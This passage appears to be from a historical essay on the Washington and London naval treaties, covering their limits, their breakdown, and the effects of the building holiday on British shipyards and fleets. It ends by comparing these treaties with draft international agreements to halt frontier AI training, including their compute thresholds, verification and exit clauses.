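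Japan's notice ended the 1922 treaty's ratio, ceilings on total tonnage, 35,000-ton limit and freeze on Pacific bases. The building holiday rested on the 1930 treaty and would have expired at the end of 1936 anyway. If the 1922 treaty had continued, all five powers could still have resumed building in 1937. The *King George V* would have been lawful as replacement tonnage, but the *Yamato* would have been nearly twice the legal size.

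### The American answer to a common upper limit

The conference to replace the treaties opened in London in December 1935. Japan again demanded equality, the others refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* reports that some delegates were relieved, because Admiral Nagano, the chief Japanese delegate, kept pressing a case that nobody else would accept. A Japanese spokesman blamed the others' refusal and denied that Japan would build up to the British level.

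Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, explained the refusal to a Senate committee that May. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936), he described the Japanese plan as a change from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Applied to the battleship ceilings, 3-3-3 would have required the United States and Britain to cut 210,000 tons each, while 5-5-5 would have let Japan build 210,000 tons more, or six ships of the largest size allowed.

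Davis argued that equal navies would have made Japan the strongest, because the three countries had different needs and were not equally vulnerable. Britain had to defend an empire on several oceans and the United States had two coasts, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. Hull had made the same point when the notice arrived. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934), he accepted that every nation was entitled to equal security but denied that this required equal armaments.

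This is persuasive if each power fights alone. A Japanese planner could answer that Japan might have to fight both of the others, whose combined ceilings were more than three times its own. But the Americans also objected to the transition, because Japan could reach a common limit only by building while the larger navies stood still or scrapped ships. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, a press report of February 1938, Washington and London might have accepted a common limit in principle if Japan had promised not to build up to it in that way. Japan never made that promise.

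Davis told the senators that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States, not just Japan, had refused to continue the ratios. Britain and the United States wanted to keep them but did not try very hard. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that President Roosevelt sent Davis and an admiral instead of cabinet members, and that both governments had other plans ready. They were confident of winning a race, and many politicians now saw government spending on warships as a way out of the Depression. "So now for a naval race!" the *Los Angeles Times* wrote in response to the walkout.

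### What the 1936 treaty kept

The United States, Britain and France signed a smaller treaty that March. Italy, which was under League sanctions over Ethiopia, joined only in December 1938. The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships and reduced their maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but did not limit fleet totals. It still required signatories to announce new ships in advance.

The treaty was to run until the end of 1942, and the text at NavWeaps has no clause allowing withdrawal on notice. The parties could instead depart from particular limits.

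| Article | When it applied | What a party could do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Use guns of up to 16 inches | None |
| 24 | The party was at war | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None, but it had to notify the others promptly |
| 25 | An outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns | Three months |
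| 26 | Some other change affected its security | Alter its building programme for that year | Three months |

Article 26 barred a party from treating another member's shipbuilding within the treaty limits as a change of circumstances, which ruled out the most common excuse for a naval race.

Davis presented this looseness as a strength. He said that Japan had denounced the 1922 treaty because of its rigidity, and that a more flexible one might last longer. He was asking the Senate to approve a treaty that he admitted had "regrettable but unavoidable" omissions, so he had reason to emphasize its merits. In its own note, Japan had objected to the ratio, not to rigidity in general, and it did not return even though the new treaty dropped the ratio. The 14-inch limit lasted little more than a year and the 35,000-ton limit little more than two.

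### The failure of the 14-inch limit

Britain had wanted smaller guns mainly to save money, while the Americans, who distrusted Japan, had asked for the escape clause in Article 4. In January 1937 the British prepared a last appeal to Tokyo, described in Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The ambassador was to say that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller navies had accepted a 14-inch limit on guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships. He was also to ask whether Japan meant to be the only one to refuse.

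The list was less impressive than it looked, since France, Italy and Germany were all building ships with 15-inch guns. Japan first replied that it opposed a qualitative limit without a quantitative one, as Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. This made sense for the weaker naval power. If the Americans could build as many ships as they liked, Japan's best hope was to build stronger ones, and a limit on guns would have removed that option. On 27 March Japan gave its final refusal, which the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, announced in Parliament (Hansard, 1937).

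The limit therefore went back to 16 inches, but too late for Britain's three 1937 battleships. Heavy guns took so long to make that the navy had to order them by late 1936, according to Navy General Board, and Japan would not reveal its decision before that deadline. The Admiralty had hoped to give the ships 16-inch guns but had to repeat the design of the *King George V*. Britain, which had proposed the 14-inch limit, built five new battleships that followed it.

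The American navy had more time. It had designed the *North Carolina* so that turrets with three 16-inch guns could replace those with four 14-inch ones. Roosevelt hesitated because he did not want the United States to be the first to adopt the larger gun. In June 1937 Hull offered Japan one more chance to accept the 14-inch limit. Japan replied that it would do so only if the Americans and British agreed to have no more battleships than Japan. Roosevelt then approved the change.

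For much of 1937 no general treaty limited battleships. The 1936 treaty was due to take effect on 1 January, but the parties did not finish ratifying it until 29 July. They had foreseen a delay and promised to keep exchanging basic details of new ships until 1 July. Britain laid down all five ships of the *King George V* class during this gap, but still designed them for 35,000 tons.

### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

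Article 4 automatically raised the limit on guns but not the limit on displacement. Navy General Board points out that some standard reference works get this wrong. To build larger ships, the parties had to use Article 25, which applied only if an outside power had a ship above the limits.

Around the end of 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo expected Japan to build at least one battleship of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. The telegram also reports that Japan's navy defended its secrecy and argued that publishing its plans would drag the country into competition. The attachés' estimate was too low, but it was closer to the *Yamato*'s real size than the later American estimate was.

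In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan for information about its new ships and offered their own in return. Japan rejected the proposals, according to the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*. The three governments had no proof that Japan had a ship that exceeded the limits, but Article 25 let each party decide how far its security required it to depart from them. They treated Japan's refusal to share the information as sufficient grounds for doing so.

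Talks began on 31 March 1938. The article required the parties to consult and try to keep any increase small, but after three months each was free to act alone. *Navy General Board* is wrong to say that they could exceed the limits only if they all agreed. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so if the first notice went out on 31 March, the wait ended on 29 June. On 30 June the parties signed a protocol that set a new limit of 45,000 tons rather than leaving tonnage unlimited.

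The Americans had asked for at least 45,000 tons, and their early sketches for a faster battleship came to more than 49,000. The British wanted about 40,000, partly because their home docks could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. Sir Stanley Goodall, the Director of Naval Construction, thought Britain could accept 43,000 if pressed. The final limit was 45,000 tons, the American figure. The United States used it for the *Iowa* class, while Britain designed the *Lion* class at about 40,550 tons with nine 16-inch guns.

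### The keels laid after the holiday

Britain could start two battleships on the first day after the holiday because the treaties had allowed planning throughout it. The British government had approved its building schedule in January 1936, a year before the first keels were laid. The schedule provided for two battleships in that year's programme, three in the next, two in each of the following two and one in the last. The Admiralty later added an eleventh ship.

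By the outbreak of war in September 1939, the five Washington powers had laid down sixteen battleships. The displacements below are the designed or declared figures.

| Country | Ships and years | Main guns | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | *King George V*, *Prince of Wales*, *Duke of York*, *Howe*, *Anson* (1937) | ten 14-inch | 35,000 tons |
| Britain | *Temeraire*, *Lion* (1939) | nine 16-inch | 40,550 tons |
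| United States | *North Carolina* (1937), *Washington* (1938), *South Dakota*, *Massachusetts* (1939) | nine 16-inch | 35,000 tons |
| Japan | *Yamato* (November 1937), *Musashi* (1938) | nine 18.1-inch | 64,000 tons |
| Italy | *Impero*, *Roma* (1938) | nine 15-inch | 35,000 tons |
| France | *Clemenceau* (1939) | eight 15-inch | 35,000 tons |

The same five navies had begun only eight capital ships in the previous fifteen years, so the rate of building rose more than tenfold. Yet it was not much faster than the negotiators of 1922 had intended. Their replacement tables allowed the three largest navies to lay down thirteen capital ships between 1937 and 1939, and those navies had laid down thirteen when the war began. The tables would also have required them to scrap an old battleship for nearly every new one. Instead they kept the old ships, and Japan was building two battleships that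 no single rival ship could match.

When the war came, Article 24 let Britain and France suspend the remaining limits. In October 1939 Britain stopped work on the *Lion* and the *Temeraire*, which it had laid down only that summer, and never finished either.

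## Effects on spending, shipyards and fighting strength

The three largest navies spent far less after 1922 than they had in 1921. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the financial year 1921 to about $330 million in 1923. Japan's fell from 484 million yen in 1921 to about 275 million in 1923. Hoffman says American spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near that level until 1934, but 1918 was a war year, so starting there exaggerates the fall.

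For Britain, Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a study of the country's naval arms industry, gives the figures year by year.

| Year to March | British naval spending |
|---|---|
| 1920 | £156.5 million |
| 1921 | £88.4 million |
| 1922 | £80.8 million |
| 1923 | £56.2 million |
| 1924 | £52.6 million |
| 1926 | £59.7 million |
| 1931 | £52.6 million |

### How much of the saving came from the treaty

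British naval spending fell by about £100 million between the first year in the table and the year to March 1923. Three-quarters of that fall came before April 1922, so the treaty, signed that February, cannot explain that part. In 1919 the Cabinet had told the armed services to assume there would be no great war for ten years, an instruction known as the Ten Year Rule. Prices also dropped sharply after 1920, so the navy's purchasing power fell by less than its budget.

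The treaty itself probably accounted for a modest share of the savings. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers totalling 172,000 tons. At the *Nelson*'s price of roughly £220 a ton, they would have cost about £38 million, or £7.6 million a year over five years. The *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, which Britain built instead, cost about £3 million a year. On these assumptions the treaty saved a little under £5 million a year, about 8 per cent of the naval budget. The saving would have been larger if the Americans and Japanese had kept building and Britain had ordered more ships to keep up.

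The American saving is harder to estimate, because Congress might not have paid for all fifteen unfinished ships. Before the conference it had rejected Wilson's second building programme, slowed the first, and cut the money for crews below what the existing fleet needed.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, concludes from such cases that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made. He quotes Katō Tomosaburō as saying that Japan had "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, report that Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister during the conference, told parliament that the agreement would allow lower military spending and leave "a little surplus for the future".

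Costlow is right that all three governments wanted to spend less, but they had not stopped building. Britain ordered its battlecruisers two years after adopting the Ten Year Rule. Japan's naval budget was still rising in 1921, and American yards were still working on the fifteen hulls. Each government could risk stopping only if the others did too, and the treaty made that possible.

### British yards without battleship orders

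Before the conference, British yards held naval orders worth nearly £12 million. Six months after the signing, those orders had fallen by 94 per cent, to £721,000. According to Miller, the Admiralty knew cancellations were likely but gave the shipbuilders little warning, and their directors still expected to build the battlecruisers.

Britain launched about 300,000 tons of warships between 1920 and 1936, less than 20,000 tons a year, compared with an average of 135,000 tons a year in the five years before the First World War. From February 1922 to September 1931, private yards received orders for two battleships, nine cruisers, nineteen destroyers, fifteen submarines and some small support ships. The five *King George V*-class battleships, later ordered within a single year, were worth almost as much to private industry as all the naval work of that period.

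Merchant shipbuilding could not replace the lost warship orders. Shipowners had replaced their wartime losses by 1921, and trade then slumped. By the end of 1923, almost a third of shipyard workers were unemployed. A typical cargo ship that had cost more than £250,000 in 1920 was on offer for less than £60,000 by 1926. Merchant ships also needed no armour or gun turrets, so orders for them would not have kept the armour and turret workshops busy.

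The Beardmore company on the Clyde tried making cars, motorcycles, locomotives and aircraft, but was losing a lot of money by 1924. In 1930 it sold its shipyard to National Shipbuilders Security, a body the industry set up to buy surplus yards and close them. Armstrong Whitworth, which had built the *Nelson*, merged with its larger rival Vickers in 1927. From 1926 the surviving warship builders met in a secret cartel, the Warshipbuilders' Committee, and fixed their prices. The navy paid more as a result, but Miller thinks that without these profits even more firms might have failed.

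#### Armour, guns and turrets

The government was slow to protect the specialist plants. In July 1923 an Admiralty minister told Parliament that some of the plant for making armour, guns and gun mountings would stand idle and that the government would give no grant for its upkeep (Hansard, 1923). Sheffield was especially exposed. According to *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, four of its steel companies had made armour, shells and gun forgings, mainly for navies.

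By November 1926 the Admiralty had changed its approach. An MP pointed out that one of Britain's five armour plants could make all the armour the country's cruisers needed until 1931, and asked what the government was doing to preserve the other plants and their technical staffs until battleship building resumed (Hansard (1926)). The First Lord replied that he had already acted, and explained a week later that each manufacturer received a share of the orders, at prices that allowed for the higher cost of small quantities (Hansard).

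This preserved some capacity but did not stop the decline. In March 1933 government planners listed the firms that could supply each part of a warship.

| Part | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| Engines | 13 |
| Hulls | 11 |
| Armour | 3 |
| Guns | 2 |
| Turret mountings | 1 |

Many of the firms in the first two rows could build only small ships. Vickers-Armstrong was the only maker of turret mountings, and the planners called it the only company left that could take large orders of every kind. The other gunmaker, Beardmore, had by then shrunk to a small core. In 1935 an official inspector found Beardmore so unstable that he suggested leaving it out of estimates of national capacity. The industrialist Sir James Lithgow bought control early the next year, partly because he advised the government on arms supply and knew that orders were coming.

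The naval treaties caused only part of this decline. The planners' list of failed or shrunken arms companies included two rifle makers that had lost their orders because the army had stopped buying. The merchant slump would have hurt the shipyards even if they had been building battlecruisers. But only navies needed thick armour plate or 1,000-ton turrets, so the treaties probably did most of the damage to the trades that made them.

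The loss of skilled people is harder to measure. Admiral Beatty warned in 1920 that men used to warship work were dispersing, and that a longer gap in building would make them harder to replace. Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, the navy's chief designer, expected a serious shortage of trained staff and mechanics. The Admiralty's designers had the *Nelson* and a series of cruisers to work on. The lack of work was probably worse for the draughtsmen and fitters in private firms who specialised in heavy turrets.

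### Why the new battleships took so long

Britain took longer to build the battleships it began in the late 1930s than it had before the First World War. It laid down the *Warspite* in October 1912 and had it in service about two and a half years later, by the spring of 1915. The *King George V* took almost four years, until December 1940, and the *Duke of York* took four and a half. The *Anson* and the *Howe* took about five, although by then the war had given the yards more urgent work.

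According to the later book version of *Planning and Profits*, shortages of skills and plant were holding up rearmament by 1937, and large guns and armour plate were severe bottlenecks. Each of the five ships needed one twin turret and two four-gun turrets, and no British firm had built a four-gun turret before. The ships needed fifteen heavy turrets in total, and Britain had had only one maker of heavy turrets four years earlier.

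The bottleneck also affected what Britain built. Naval Gazing's *The King George V class* describes the ships as lightly armed and only adequately armoured, but argues that correcting either fault would have caused delays that Britain could not accept. In 1941 Britain began one more battleship, the *Vanguard*, designed around four turrets from the First World War. The navy had removed them from the *Courageous* and the *Glorious* when it converted those ships into aircraft carriers.

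A long gap in orders did not have to cause such long delays. American yards had not begun a capital ship since before the treaty, yet they finished the *North Carolina* in three and a half years. Ships had also become more complicated since 1912, so even a healthy industry might have needed more than two and a half years.

Miller mainly blames the British Cabinet. Official planners had identified the bottlenecks by 1933, and no treaty prevented the government from paying for new turret shops or armour plant. Ministers waited until they could agree on which enemy to prepare for, and worried about cost and public opinion. Large orders resumed only in 1936. The holiday explains much of the loss of capacity, but the government could have begun restoring that capacity three years sooner.

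Money remained a limit after that. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the British official history of war production, the Admiralty wanted twenty capital ships by 1942, but the government would pay for only fifteen. In late 1937 the Chancellor of the Exchequer rejected a request to order as many ships the following year as in the previous one, partly on the grounds that industry could not build them. He may have been right by then, but he also had a budget to protect.

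### Ships that grew old together

Twelve of Britain's fifteen capital ships in the early 1930s had entered service between 1915 and 1917. Britain had built them as fast as it could during its naval race with Germany, so they would also wear out within a few years of one another. Under the 1922 replacement tables, Britain would have laid down their successors over nine years, but the 1930 extension of the building holiday removed the first six of those years.

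A navy that keeps fifteen capital ships for 26 years each has to start a new one about every 21 months. If it starts none for fifteen years, it falls eight or nine ships behind, though Britain had built two in that time.

In the mid-1930s, planners expected seven British battleships, 24 cruisers and 83 destroyers to be over age by 1942, although no treaty had stopped Britain from building cruisers and destroyers. So many ships were ageing out together because they had been mass-produced during the war, and the holiday made the problem worse for battleships. Replacing and modernising the fleet would cost between £250 million and £300 million over five years, at least four times the recent annual rate of spending on naval construction.

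Ageing ships also had to leave service for refits when they were most needed. At the end of 1938 British yards were refitting or modernising about 125,000 tons of warships. The navy could have spread this work over the 1920s and early 1930s, but governments were unwilling to pay for it then.

### Whether the pause stored up a larger race

If a pause only delays building, total construction should catch up once the pause ends. The next table compares the capital ships that the three largest navies gave up in 1922, after the bargain over the *Mutsu*, with those they laid down from 1937 to 1941. It leaves out eight planned Japanese ships on which no work had begun in 1921. Tonnages in the last column are design figures.

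| Power | New ships given up in 1922 | Laid down 1937–41 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 ships, 552,800 tons | 10 ships, 390,000 tons |
| Britain | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 8 ships, about 298,000 tons |
| Japan | 6 ships, 255,300 tons | 4 ships, 256,000 tons |
| Total | 23 ships, 980,100 tons | 22 ships, about 944,000 tons |

The totals are almost the same, but this is probably a coincidence. The ships of 1921 were additions to the fleets, while many of those begun after 1936 were overdue replacements, at least on paper. Britain, which had given up the fewest ships in 1922, later began twice as many as it had given up. The original replacement schedule allowed the three navies 39 new battleships between 1931 and 1939, but they had begun only 22 by the end of 1941.

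The dates help to separate a rebound from preparation for war. The three navies laid down 13 of the 22 ships before September 1939, no more than the number scheduled for those years in the 1922 tables. They laid down the other nine after the war began. Six of those nine were American. The United States ordered four of them between December 1938 and July 1939, as the danger of war in Europe grew, and two in June 1940, as France fell.

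The five battleships Britain began in 1937 look most like a rebound, since the navy had old ships to replace and had made its plans before the ban ended. The United States had cancelled the most ships and had an equally old fleet, but it began only one battleship that year and one the next. A backlog evidently did not lead to a rush of building unless the government also felt threatened.

British spending on the army and air force is a useful comparison, because no treaty had limited their size. *Early Replacement* gives estimated spending on equipment and stores for each.

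| Service | Year to March 1934 | Year to March 1939 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | £20.9 million | £82.9 million | 4 times |
| Army | £6.9 million | £67.6 million | 10 times |
| Air force | £9.4 million | £109.9 million | 12 times |

If the end of the naval limits had driven British rearmament, spending on the navy should have grown faster than spending on the army and air force, but it grew more slowly. This does not rule out a rebound in naval spending after the limits ended, because the navy had started from a higher level and the government gave priority to air defence. But the threat from Germany explains the growth in all three services, while the expiry of the treaties could explain only the navy's.

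Hoffman also attributes rearmament to the aggression of Japan, Germany and Italy. This explains the growth in the number of ships better than the growth in their size. Once Japan had left the treaties and begun the *Yamato*, the Americans and British raised their tonnage limit, so the end of the treaty system did set off a competition in ship size.

### The dispute over the treaties and Japan

Critics of the treaties argue that they left the United States and Britain too weak to deter Japan. In Costlow's article, the naval historian John Maurer says both governments made "a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to preserve the treaty system instead of using its collapse to justify rearmament. Maurer and Maurer recount that Roosevelt kept trying to bring Japan back by showing restraint, even after it had left the London conference. Japanese naval leaders concluded that America's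 industrial strength would matter little if its politicians would not use it.

The critics' best evidence is a Japanese government paper from September 1941, which warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn and that Japan might then have to surrender without a fight. This gave Japan's leaders a reason to attack before the new American ships were finished. If the United States had started building earlier, Japan would have had a shorter opportunity to do so, or none.

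The 1922 schedule gives a rough idea of what an earlier start could have meant. On paper, it would have given the United States thirteen new battleships by the end of 1941 and Japan eight. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, the United States had two new ones, and Japan's *Yamato* was about to enter service. A ten-year holiday followed by steady replacement would have left the Americans with a more modern fleet than the fifteen-year holiday did. More battleships might not have prevented the attack, however, since Japan used carrier aircraft and mainly targeted battleships.

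Defenders reply that a treaty cannot be blamed for the lack of ships that it allowed but Congress did not fund. Hoffman writes that from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties permitted and delayed the completion of those it approved. President Hoover did not ask for any new ships. When Roosevelt began building in 1933, he had to use money meant for economic recovery. In 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its limit for aircraft carriers, while Japan had reached its own.

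Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) adds that in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach full treaty strength until 1942. It also quotes Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930 and later ran the War Department, as blaming "Congress and the President, supported by the public" for the shortage of ships. Stimson was defending a treaty he had negotiated, but the unused tonnage supports his claim.

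This defence works well for carriers, cruisers and destroyers. It is weaker for battleships, because the treaties prohibited new American construction until 1937. Costlow also writes that Congress hesitated to pay for new or modernised ships because a later agreement might require the navy to scrap them, and that the Admiralty found it awkward to request more carriers while politicians were discussing further cuts. If so, the treaties also discouraged some of the building they allowed.

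It is hard to say how much the expectation of further limits mattered, because Congress had been cutting naval programmes before any treaty, and the Depression then gave it another reason to save money. The expectation may have strengthened Congress's reluctance to spend but probably did not create it.

Both sides also have to guess what Japan would have done without limits. Hoffman estimates that if the 1921 programmes had been completed, Japan's capital-ship fleet would have been 55 per cent the size of America's, not much below its treaty ratio. He argues that the treaties restrained Japan more than the United States, because Japan was building steadily and the United States was not. Japan's naval building programmes fell to their lowest post-war level in 1930 and 1931, when a government that favoured the treaties was in power.

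StrategyPage argues that if the race had continued through the 1920s, Japan would have run out of money first and would then have had to give up its place as a leading naval power or go to war. The financial prediction is plausible, since the navy was already a heavy burden on Japan's budget in 1921. The prediction of war is more doubtful, because Japan's leaders in those years generally preferred to come to terms with the Americans and British and might have accepted a smaller navy.

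The scenario also assumes that Congress would have kept paying. Congress might well have paid to finish the ships that were more than half built, which would have given the United States a large lead by the mid-1920s. But its record before and after the conference suggests that it would not have paid for another programme, and Japan could then have slowly closed the gap.

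## How a moratorium on frontier AI training would work

The building holiday stopped yards from laying keels for new battleships but left most modern ships in service. A moratorium on frontier AI training would similarly let developers keep running their existing models but stop them from training new ones above a stated size. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and they come from a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese.

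### Training runs, FLOP and inference

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to a question or an instruction. There are often hundreds of billions of them. A training run sets them automatically. Computers show the model examples, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

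The first stage, pre-training, uses very large collections of text and other data. In post-training, the developer trains the resulting model further, for example by rewarding it when it writes a computer program that works. Inference means using a finished model to produce outputs, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Companies can use the same specialised chips for training and inference, so owning chips does not prove that a company is building a new model.

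The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One such operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total is roughly:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) uses a hundred times as much computation as a run of 10²² FLOP.

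The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, is a common yardstick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s, used at a realistic half of their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in twelve days, and 100,000 chips, fewer than the largest data centres hold, would reach it in less than three hours.

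### The thresholds in the most detailed draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that AI much more intelligent than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty, with a commentary on each article. The treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

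The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Size of run | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | free | free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | needs approval and monitoring | needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | needs approval and monitoring | banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned | banned |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, a new international technical body could halt the run. That body could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

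The ban would begin below the amount of computation that developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use computation as a proxy, much as the naval powers used displacement and calibre, and set the limit low because they do not know how much computation would produce a dangerous model.

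Counting operations also requires a rule, because developers can save time by training with less precise numbers, and converting these operations to their higher-precision equivalent would make the run look smaller. The draft requires the developer to report the converted total or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

A limit on FLOP also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. The draft relies on an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Some advances come suddenly, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

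For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. This goes much further than the naval treaties, which left designers free to plan the next generation of ships. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But a handful of people with ordinary computers can begin work on a new method, and the authors accept that this would be hard to detect. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, but without them the limit on FLOP would gradually lose its effect.

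### Existing models, inference and chips

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to copy. No government could recall all those copies, so the draft lets people keep and use existing models but limits how much further they can train them. It does this by setting a lower threshold for post-training, which it defines to include any further training of a model made before the agreement.

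Inference on existing models would also continue, but on chips that inspectors could monitor. The draft's rules cover any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find all such groups in its territory and place them in declared facilities, and would then update its list of them every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Factories could still make AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each chip from production to installation.

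Inspectors at the declared sites would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together had to exchange data much faster than chips doing inference, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's account. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

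It is harder to check what an existing model is being used for. A capable enough model could do AI research itself, and inspecting a data centre's power supply or cables would not distinguish this from any other inference. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder the longer development continued. Developers have since trained stronger models, so an agreement signed now would be more likely to need controls on inference as well.

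The rules for undeclared sites have a different weakness. Inspecting a suspected secret data centre would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers protection and asylum.

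Members could answer a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, even in countries that had never joined. The Washington treaty set no penalties. A country could leave the AI agreement on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. It therefore could not start building as soon as its obligations ended, as Japan did in 1937. A major power might refuse to give up its chips, however. The proposal itself mentions North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

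The AI draft's article on training cites the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, and its commentary says that the treaty's limits on warship displacement forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The commentary conflates two rules, since the displacement limit applied only to new ships and the treaty ordered the scrapping through lists of named ships. The draft has no equivalent to those lists, because it leaves every existing model in use.

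The second citation, in the article on chips, is more accurate. It refers to the powers' declarations of their capital ships and tonnage and their promise to notify one another of replacements. But the powers did this without inspections, whereas the AI draft would send inspectors to every declared site. Scher and colleagues say they cite precedents to show that such rules are politically feasible, and that a precedent does not prove a rule will work.

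### How the halt would end

The draft treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests that governments might lift the limits once researchers had shown over several years that they could make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and once experts agreed that the solutions worked. But both the United States and China would have to agree to any change, so either could keep the halt in force indefinitely.

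*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the ending in more detail. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a similar limit on training computation. It also assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke's survey covers eight cases, including the Washington treaty, several agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, and the treaties on climate change and the ozone layer. None of them includes a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their clauses mostly cover members that want to leave while the problem remains. Finke considers the Washington treaty relevant because it put numerical limits on weapons that nobody had yet built.

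He then compares possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. An accurate condition holds only when the risk has fallen, and a verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two columns show how much freedom a condition leaves each government and how well similar conditions have worked in past treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
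|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | medium | high | low | medium |
| A fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No serious AI incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A single global AI project | medium | high | low | low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions that members agree on later | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

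A date is the easiest condition to check, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but nobody yet knows how to define how much would be enough. Finke therefore combines the two. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

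The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. The institute's draft keeps the limits in place until both leading powers consent to change them, whereas under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for them to expire. Governments would probably find his plan easier to sign for that reason.

Finke points out that with a fixed end date, developers who expected the limit to lapse would also use the time to prepare for a faster start, as the British Admiralty did before January 1937, and would lobby governments as the date approached. He thinks members might have to tighten the limits during the agreement to compensate. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, after five years the same result would take only 1/243 of the computation. To hold abilities at the same level, members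 would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Members could also leave early after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. About 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

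His reasoning assumes a limit so high that only a frontier data centre could reach it. It does not apply to the institute's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary building could reach in less than two weeks. The institute's twelve months are instead meant to give inspectors time to remove a departing country's chips.

If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington treaty. But that treaty only barred members from leaving before the end of 1936, so it is better evidence for a guaranteed minimum term than for a treaty with no exit.

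### Company pauses and talks between governments in 2026

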